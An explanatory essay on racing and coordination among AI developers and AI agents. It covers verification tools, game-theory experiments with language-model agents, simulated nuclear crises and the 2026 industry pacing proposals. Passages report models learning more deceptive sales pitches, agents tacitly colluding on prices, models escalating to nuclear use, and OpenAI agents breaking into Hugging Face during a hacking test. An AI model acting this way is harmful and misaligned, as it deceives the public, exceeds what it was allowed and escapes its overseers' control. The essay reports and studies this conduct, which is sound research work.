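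Spy satellites also helped both to run an arms race and to limit it. They went into orbit on rockets derived from missiles, and their photographs helped each side choose targets. But they also corrected American fears about Soviet missiles in the early 1960s, and let the two countries verify the arms limits they agreed to in 1972. A tool can therefore be worth building even if it gives racers some help, provided it shortens detection time by more than it speeds up the race.

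Suppose the detection lag and the longest tolerable lag are both six months. A specialised inspection tool that halves the detection lag and makes research 10% faster leaves a comfortable margin, because a breach is detected after three months and the longest tolerable lag is still about five and a half. A general research assistant that cuts the detection lag by a third but doubles the speed of research does harm, because detection takes four months and the longest tolerable lag falls to three. Secure cameras, chip registers and tests for forged training records are closer to the inspection tool, while better coding models are closer to the research assistant, even if inspectors also use them.

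Companies have less reason to pay for the specialised tools, because a device that proves they aren't cheating adds little to their sales. Most methods for verifying AI agreements still need years of research, so governments or charities would probably have to fund much of it.

Faster AI progress can make things worse even when it brings the remedy and the danger forward by the same factor, because governments may still take just as long to adopt the remedy. Suppose an inspection system will be ready in 24 months, governments will need another 18 months to adopt it, and dangerous AI will arrive in 48 months. Governments will then finish with six months to spare. If AI progress doubles in speed, the system will be ready in 12 months and the danger will arrive in 24. If governments still need 18 months to adopt the system, they will finish six months too late.

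AI might help officials draft rules and train inspectors, but much of the delay comes from negotiating and building trust. Governments can do some of that before the tools exist by agreeing on what inspectors may see and how to respond to a breach. If that preparation cut the delay from 18 months to 12, the inspection system in this example would be in place just as the dangerous AI arrived.

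## What do AI agents do in contests and shared-resource games today?

Researchers have begun to test AI systems in small versions of these games. Most of the players are language models acting as agents, meaning they choose the moves themselves. The experiments test some common assumptions about how machines compete and cooperate, but they can't show how a superintelligence would handle an arms race.

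*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among AI agents into three kinds, based on whether the agents share goals and whether people need them to cooperate or compete. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, as when two self-driving cars swerve into each other while trying to avoid a crash. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and it includes races and the overuse of shared resources even when nobody fights. Collusion is cooperation where people rely on the agents to compete, as in a market. The paper also lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely, including private information, selection pressure and the difficulty of making promises that others trust.

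### Paying for protection that everyone shares

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,950 games played by five language models from five companies. Six players start each game with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pot. If the pot reaches 120, players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a disaster may destroy everyone's remaining units, with a probability stated in advance.

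If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each ends up with an average of 4 when the risk of disaster is 90%, and 36 when it is 10%. Reaching the target is worthwhile only when the risk is above 50%. Even then, nobody gains by paying alone, so nobody paying is an equilibrium. As in a stag hunt, everyone paying a fair share is also an equilibrium, and at high risk so are many unequal splits that add up to exactly 120. When people played by these rules in an earlier experiment, half of the groups reached the target at a risk of 90%, and none did at 10%.

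Four of the AI models paid about 20 units at every level of risk above zero, and the fifth, Grok 4.20, usually paid far more. Four of the five also paid when there was no risk, although paying then helped nobody. When Huynh and colleagues removed the moral language from the instructions, payments changed little. Adding a statement that only the player's own final cash mattered had a larger effect. The table shows average payments out of 40, all with the neutral wording.

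| Model | No risk, goal unstated | No risk, told to maximise own cash | 10% risk, told the same | 90% risk, told the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from paying little at low risk to paying its share at high risk. A very cautious player might pay 20 units to avoid a 10% risk, so Claude's and Gemini's payments aren't necessarily mistakes. But when asked separately which choice earned more on average, both models mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, even though their payments stayed almost the same.

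All-Gemini groups reached the target every time. A test that counted only successes would rate them as perfect cooperators, but they may simply have divided the 120-unit target equally among six players. All-Qwen groups reached it in only 2% of games, because players usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. When one Qwen player joined five Gemini players, the group succeeded in 11 of 30 games.

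More generous players could make up for such a lapse. One Grok player was enough for a group with five Qwen players to succeed in most games. But groups of Grok players kept contributing long after the pot was full, and kept an average of only 5 units each. An agreement among AI agents would face the same tradeoff. One lapse can ruin an agreement that requires only the exact amount needed, but adding a safety margin means everyone has to contribute more.

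Huynh and colleagues ran only ten games for each combination of conditions. They also chose the kind of models a company might use to run many agents at once, and stronger models may pay more attention to the odds.

### Does reasoning make agents more selfish?

In early experiments, some models ruined a shared resource even when this hurt them too. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource such as a lake of fish. Suppose the lake holds 100 tonnes, and whatever remains each month doubles, up to that limit. Each copy can take 10 tonnes a month forever. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 tonnes double to 50, and taking the same catch the next month empties the lake. Only the largest models ever kept the resource going, and the best of them did so in fewer than 54% of runs.

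Agents in GovSim did better when they could talk to each other. They also did better when their instructions included a reminder that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a sustainable amount, and *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reproduces this second result. The reminder's effect suggests that the early models often failed to foresee the result of their choices. Overuse still occurs, and *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes a self-defeating case among four agents that shared an electricity reserve, each instructed only to keep its own supply running.

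A model that foresees the consequences may still decide to leave contributing to the others. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven copies of a model 20 tokens each per round for 15 rounds. The experiment multiplied their contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally, so with all seven in one group, a contributor got back about 0.23 of each token. Agents could also join a group whose members could punish or reward each other. The instructions didn't mention any goal.

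Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, about the same as people in the original experiment, and GPT-4o contributed 13.7. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally gave less. OpenAI's o1-preview contributed 9.2 and o1-mini 5.4. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also found that o1 cooperated less than GPT-4o, and that o1 lowered cooperation over time in groups that contained both.

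Within one model, OpenAI's o3-mini, contributions instead rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at the lowest setting to 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. At the highest setting, these contributions should have left each agent with about 47.5 tokens a round, but agents ended up with 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed. Punishments probably account for the loss, because each one takes 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the victim.

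Newer results also suggest that reasoning isn't the main cause of selfish choices. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma, and told each to maximise its own points. When games were played only once, every model except the older GPT-4o nearly always chose the selfish option, including two that aren't reasoning models. That was the correct choice given the instruction. By contrast, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and instructions when the prisoner's dilemma was repeated.

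A government would presumably tell its agents to serve its interests, so the models in *CoopEval* are closer to the agents in a race between states than models without a stated goal are. But even small changes in a game can reverse the results. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see. In one game, without step-by-step reasoning, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 100% of the time when it saw no past rounds, 0.2% with one, 99% with three and never with five. With 80, it averaged 67% over three runs, and the spread was so wide that it probably cooperated almost always in two runs and almost never in the third. In another game, it cooperated nearly every time, however much history it saw.

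Groups of agents can also match the overall human pattern of cooperation even when individual agents react differently than people do to their neighbours' choices. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found this by comparing agents with people in a repeated game played on a network. Researchers therefore can't assume that simulated agents will respond as people would when a treaty changes the rules.

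### Rules that bring cooperation back

Tewolde and colleagues then added rules that might make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. If the players sign a contract that transfers 2 from anyone who defects to the other player, defecting alone is worth 1 and cooperating alone is worth 2, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

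Another rule let players hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone could read in advance. The models proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. The other rules relied on memory, with players either meeting the same partner repeatedly or seeing a record of each new partner's past behaviour.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, averaged over the four games. The last column shows what happened when simulated users kept switching to the more successful models.

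| Added rule | Original mix of models | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners, with a long record | 23% | not tested |
| New partners, with a short record | 32% | not tested |
| Same partner each round | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Contracts and mediators did well partly because the game enforced them. Rival states have no such enforcer, so these results show that models can use binding promises once a way to enforce them exists. Repeated play needs no enforcer, and rival powers do face each other year after year. However, players in this experiment always had an 80% chance of another round, whereas a race to build AGI may have a final round that decides the outcome.

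Tewolde and colleagues also included a stag hunt, where trust alone should be enough for players to reach the better equilibrium. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose it. Most of the added rules fixed this, but the result suggests that AI agents won't always solve even the easiest coordination problems on their own.

The last column suggests that selection can favour cooperators, but it doesn't always. Huynh and colleagues calculated what would happen in their game if agents copied whichever models earned more. When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen, which contributed least. At a 90% risk of disaster, the models favoured by selection reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random.

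To see why, suppose five players each pay 20 units, the sixth pays 18, and the pot misses its target by 2. With a 90% risk of losing what they have left, the sixth player expects to keep 2.2 units and the others 2. If the sixth had paid the last 2 units, all six would have kept 20. The shortfall left everyone much worse off, but the player who caused it still did better than the other five, and selection within a group favors players who do better than the rest.

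In larger populations that mixed at random, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. A model in these populations also competed with players in other groups, so ruining its own group put it at a disadvantage. The winner changed if selection was weak or if one model was absent. Huynh and colleagues also cite an earlier study of a similar game in which selection pushed larger groups towards selfishness.

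Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, found that the result also depends on the model. Their agents could give resources to each other, and after each of ten generations the most successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Donations rose over time among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o, with no reliable increase for Gemini 1.5. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that some of this change might have come from how newcomers rewrote their strategies rather than from selection, and adds a comparison group without selection to separate the two effects.

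### Simulated nuclear crises

The political scientist Kenneth Payne tested how models behave when each could destroy the other. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match what they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

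GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 64% of its games, Gemini in 79% and Claude in 86%. In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. When one side took a nuclear step, from an alert to an attack, the other became less aggressive only 25% of the time.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme step, and the simulation replaced it with all-out war. Payne had included such accidents to imitate miscommunication and technical failure. Only the side that suffered an accident knew it was one, so its rival could not tell a mistake from an attack.

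GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. It was usually restrained in its four games without one, and lost them all. In the eight games with a deadline, it won six and used battlefield nuclear weapons every time. Its rivals had come to predict restraint, and some did so again just before it attacked. Other states could make the same mistake about a country that keeps an arms agreement until shortly before it expires.

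Copies of the same model didn't reliably make peace either. A game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for the full 40 turns. Each model played itself only once, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that similar AI systems would naturally agree to a truce.

The design of the experiment probably encouraged some of the aggression. Every game had a winner and nobody suffered real losses, so a model playing to win had little reason to concede. In some scenarios, the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. Models in those games argued for acting before the balance of power shifted, as Fearon's theory predicts, but that argument was nearly in their instructions already. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate their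 effect from that of other scenario details.

Payne reports that in an earlier study of a crisis between the United States and China, language models were more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the situation. The new results are a good reason not to let such models make decisions in a crisis, but they are weaker evidence on whether AI could help prevent one. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) is more relevant to that question because it includes scenarios about arms control and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

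### Winning customers and voters

Commercial competition can reward bad behaviour that nobody asked for. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, with instructions to stay truthful. Another AI model played 20 invented characters who chose between competing versions, and El and Zou trained the two small models on the versions that won.

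After training, Llama's sales pitches won about 56% of contests against those of its untrained version. Real people also chose the trained version's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. Qwen's social media posts won up to 57.5% of the time after training, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm.

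Some of the headline figures make the results look worse than they are. The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those numbers come from two different training methods. Under the method that produced the larger sales gain, deception rose by 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%. The summary's election figures combine results from two different models.

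Deception and success didn't always increase together. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, although the posts won slightly more often. One version of Qwen misrepresented products about 50% more often than before, with almost no gain in sales. The main comparison is also with untrained models, so further training of any kind might have caused some of the change.

Even a small effect could matter if every seller used the same method. A seller wins about 56% of customers if it alone uses the trained Llama model. If its rival uses the model too, each gets half the customers again, but both make slightly more misleading claims than before, so customers are worse informed. Like the bakers who both opened on Sundays, each seller would still lose customers if it alone stopped using the model.

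### Prices that rise without an agreement

Price cutting is also a race between sellers, and AI may already be helping them end it at their customers' expense. In a 2020 experiment, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate and had no instructions to collude. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

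Few businesses could wait through that many rounds, but language models don't need that many. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that agents built on GPT-4 quickly reached high prices. Harmless-looking changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another experiment, in which simulated firms run by language models divided up a market by specialising in different products, again without communicating.

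The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing software around 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station adjusted its prices. Where two stations competed locally and both seemed to have adopted the software, their profit margins rose by more than a quarter. Margins didn't rise where only one of the two had adopted it, or where a station that adopted it had no local competitor. The increase took about a year to appear, which is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other, although the study couldn't observe the programs themselves.

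German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database, so a rival can discover a price cut within minutes and respond the same day. A station that undercuts its rivals therefore makes very little profit from it before they retaliate. AI developers, however, can hide what they are working on for months, so software that keeps petrol prices high wouldn't necessarily produce restraint in a race to build AI.

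These markets also show that ending a race can harm people outside it. Both petrol stations benefit when they stop undercutting each other, but their customers pay higher prices. Hammond and colleagues treat collusion as a separate failure for this reason. *Institutional AI* cites a 2026 study by Affonso in which shopping platforms and sellers, without any agreement, learned strategies that together exploited the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. A test that rewarded AI agents only for cooperating would count both cases as successes, so it should also measure the effects on people outside the group.

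### When everyone can write a good application

AI can also lower the cost of competing for a fixed prize. Suppose two equally good applicants want a job worth 100 to each of them, and each one's chance of getting it equals their share of the total effort. If a unit of effort costs 1, each does best to put in 25 units. If AI halves that cost for both, each does best to put in 50. Each still spends 25 and has an even chance, so the entire saving goes into extra effort. If only one applicant has the AI, that applicant's chance rises to two-thirds.

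In this example, an employer can't learn from effort who would do the job well. In practice employers often can, and *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies what happens when they no longer can. It uses data on coding jobs from Freelancer.com, where workers submit a short written proposal and a price. Before language models became common, workers who put more effort into tailoring a proposal were also more likely to complete the job successfully. A proposal tailored one standard deviation better than average improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on a site where most bids were between $30 and $250.

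In April 2023 the site introduced an AI tool that wrote proposals. Among proposals written with the tool, workers tended to put less effort into the better-tailored ones. After language models became widespread, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored proposal, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without written proposals, so employers could judge workers only by price and public information such as ratings. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, and they had lost their main way to show that they were worth the higher price. These percentages come from a model, not from observed hiring after ChatGPT appeared.

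Reducing the effort needed to compete can therefore leave the odds of winning unchanged when all the rivals have the same tools and effort reveals nothing about them. On Freelancer.com, the effort workers put into proposals did reveal something about them, and losing that information changed who won. In the simulation, wages fell by 5%, employers were less than 1% better off, and the total value that workers and employers got from the market fell by about 1%, even though workers no longer had to spend time writing proposals.

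## What has the race between AI developers shown so far?

The companies building advanced AI are in a race themselves, and in 2026 several of their leaders said publicly that the race was going too fast. Their attempts to slow it down are the closest we have come to testing whether rivals who see a danger can act on it together.

Earlier evidence came mostly from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players run governments and AI companies. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew lessons from 43 sessions between 2020 and 2024. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but then struggled to maintain them, and racing made the simulated world less stable. These lessons are only a rough guide to what governments would do, because they are the impressions of people who ran the game and the players had nothing real to lose.

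### From a dropped pledge to a call for slower progress

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It removed that pledge in February 2026, and its new policy didn't commit it to pausing without a significant lead over its competitors. By June it was offering to slow down if every rival did the same.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government treat powerful AI models like aircraft. Outside experts would test them for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse), and officials could block any model that failed. He thought stricter rules might become necessary later, but he didn't yet want to slow progress for its own sake.

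In July, an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" gave the idea of a managed slowdown its name. The same month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR later found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to a Bloomberg report summarised on 11 September in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The next day, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as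 badly as OpenAI's could take over much of the internet.

Amodei had seen little point in the pause that an open letter proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thought that an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way.
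2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that Amodei was right. Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

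Governments were less receptive. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that whoever wins AI wins. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. On 18 September, an antitrust suit was filed over an alleged pact among AI companies to slow down.

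Altman argued for common standards at the United Nations. On 23 September he told the Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable (Stanciuc 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security.

### What governments agreed to

After a summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold further talks. American and Chinese officials met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Eleven days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) praised the two countries' progress, citing the September hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation. A hotline could keep either country from mistaking an accident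 for an attack, but it doesn't limit what AI systems they can train.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets out voluntary controls (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to the text in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026), each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The companies will also meet to set standards, which the signers say may later be worth making law.

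None of those four layers limits how fast a company can go. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Companies could therefore pass very different tests and all say they had complied, and a company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. But every signer accepted that outsiders should check its controls, and the signers included Meta and Nvidia as well as the companies whose leaders had called for a slowdown.

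### Six weeks and a ceiling

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and make it harder to steal. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his argument that this is a substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If China kept going at full speed, six weeks would use up between 12% and 23% of such a lead.

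The delay looks smaller given how fast Anthropic is moving. After studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Associated Press, via WPXI). At that pace, a company that stopped all work for six weeks a year would lose about 12% of its progress and still improve much faster than before. But Anthropic kept running smaller experiments during the pause, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

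Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei compares this to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, and to let a regulator extend it.

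A wait of this kind delays progress by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If developing the next model would take 180 days with the old AI and 120 days with the new one, a 30-day wait would delay the next model by 10 days.

| Wait before using the new AI | Time to develop the next model |
|---|---|
| None | 120 days |
| 14 days | about 125 days |
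| 60 days | 140 days |
| 90 days | 150 days |

The 14-day wait adds less than 5 days in this example. It would add more if the new AI were a much better researcher than the old one, which is also when slowing down would matter most.

A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough, starting with whether people could reliably monitor what its models were doing. Altman called this "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

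The thresholds need a common measure of ability. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for one in an essay on 22 November. The company prefers to base it on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower perplexity means better prediction.

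Companies can't easily compare these scores. Suppose one company's model treats a word as a single piece and gives it a probability of 1 in 9. Another company's model splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1 in 3. Both models predict the whole word equally well, but their perplexities are 9 and 3. Pachocki admits that such comparisons are difficult and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company could therefore make its AI much more capable without appearing to approach a threshold. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from the company's own code.

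### Which obstacles have moved?

The obstacle to coordination that has shrunk most is companies' uncertainty about whether their rivals see a problem at all. Before September, a company that worried about the speed of the race could suspect that its competitors didn't. Now each knows that the others have publicly expressed the same worry. That should help if the race is a stag hunt, in which each company would slow down if it expected the others to do the same.

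Some of the companies have also held back in practice. OpenAI says its pause in September came at a "real competitive cost". Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June, and Amodei later said that this had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months. In a simple prisoner's dilemma, nobody would hold back alone. But each company also had its own reasons to be careful, since it would suffer first if a thief copied its model or its agents hacked someone. Anthropic was also ahead, which was roughly the condition for holding back in its February policy, and it might not hold back if it fell behind.

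Companies still know little about what their rivals are doing. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether others apply comparable standards. Evaluators embedded in the companies are meant to fix this, and METR's work at Anthropic shows that they can find important information. METR reported that Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before, which does little to support the company's case that it is being careful.

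The blogger Zvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. The same difficulty has made arms control rare. He also worries that companies could write risk reports that satisfy a legal requirement without revealing much.

The six-week delay is hard to check too. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. The company's new products still came out as planned. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October, as a business risk in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The newsletter accepts that something was probably delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. Securities law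 therefore gives rivals a little of the verification they otherwise lack, though it doesn't show whether the delay made the next model any safer.

Pacing between countries is much harder to verify. Amodei suggests a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* replies that satellites could count missiles but can't measure how fast AI is improving itself. It prefers the precedent of 1963, when the nuclear powers banned tests in the air, in space and under water but still allowed underground tests, which they couldn't reliably detect. Negotiators who followed this example would start with the largest training runs and leave out what they couldn't detect.

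For now, each company can end its restraint whenever it likes, because nobody has agreed on a penalty for breaking commitments. The White House accord sets none, and OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce its limits or what part governments would play. Amodei has gone further by asking for a law that would let a regulator block the training or release of models that reach a given level of ability without adequate safeguards. He wants companies that obey the law to remain liable for harm.

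### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. An agreement to release new products more slowly could be illegal even if its motive is good. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because engineers who competed on price would do unsafe work. The court rejected the argument, holding that competitors can't defend such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. An AI company that defended a slowdown pact on safety grounds would be making a very similar claim.

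Amodei admits that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Companies can still slow down separately, jointly ask Congress for a law, and write many kinds of safety standards. These legal limits probably help explain why Anthropic described its steps as unilateral and addressed so many of its proposals to legislators. Copying a competitor's public announcement isn't normally illegal by itself, so anyone alleging a pact has to show that the companies agreed to one.

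In 2021 the legal scholars Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield found that several kinds of cooperation on AI safety could conflict with competition law, depending on how companies designed them. Judges have good reasons to be suspicious. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled. AI companies that agreed to slow down could likewise neglect safety research while they faced less competition. A narrow exemption might cover agreements on testing and waiting periods, made with a regulator present, but not agreements on prices or ordinary products.

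### Who gains from a slower race?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to obtain rules that favoured it. Economists call this regulatory capture, and George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. The charge has some force. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. An Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

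The economist Alex Tabarrok answers that regulatory capture normally happens slowly and mostly out of sight, while people are arguing about AI rules in public, and many distrust the industry. The November essay also shows that Amodei now wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, a position that a company seeking weak rules would be unlikely to take.

Asking who would bear the burden of each rule is more useful than guessing at Anthropic's motives. If testing a model cost $10 million, that would be 10% of annual revenue for a company earning $100 million and 0.02% for one earning $50 billion. Compulsory testing could therefore protect the largest companies, although Amodei's June proposal would have exempted models trained with less than a set amount of computing power. A waiting period would mostly affect the leading company. If it applied only to models that advanced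 the frontier, competitors could catch up while the leader waited. Companies can also support a good rule for selfish reasons, as chemical companies with substitutes to sell did when governments phased out CFCs.

Investors didn't treat the delay as bad news. Anthropic had raised $81 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market listing on record, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay. Funds that track a major index had to buy the shares by the end of that day, so it is unclear how much the essay contributed to the rise.

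Other critics think pacing is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence. Zvi criticizes what Amodei calls the "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company pushes others to copy its safety practices. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Zvi accepts that this works. But Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and staying there also pushes its rivals to go faster. He also doesn't think even Anthropic's best practices are nearly good enough.

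### Why Beijing sees a trap

Amodei's plan makes Beijing's suspicion easy to understand. He wants the United States to slow down without losing its lead. He would restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists these measures alongside his call for cooperation. If both countries stopped where they are now, China would stay 6 to 12 months behind for as long as the agreement lasted. If both slowed down instead while the restrictions tightened, China might fall further behind.

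Amodei has a serious reason for this. A country without a lead has no time to spare for safety, and he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But China can't rely on a promise to use the lead only for safety. This is the commitment problem again, and the hotline doesn't address it.

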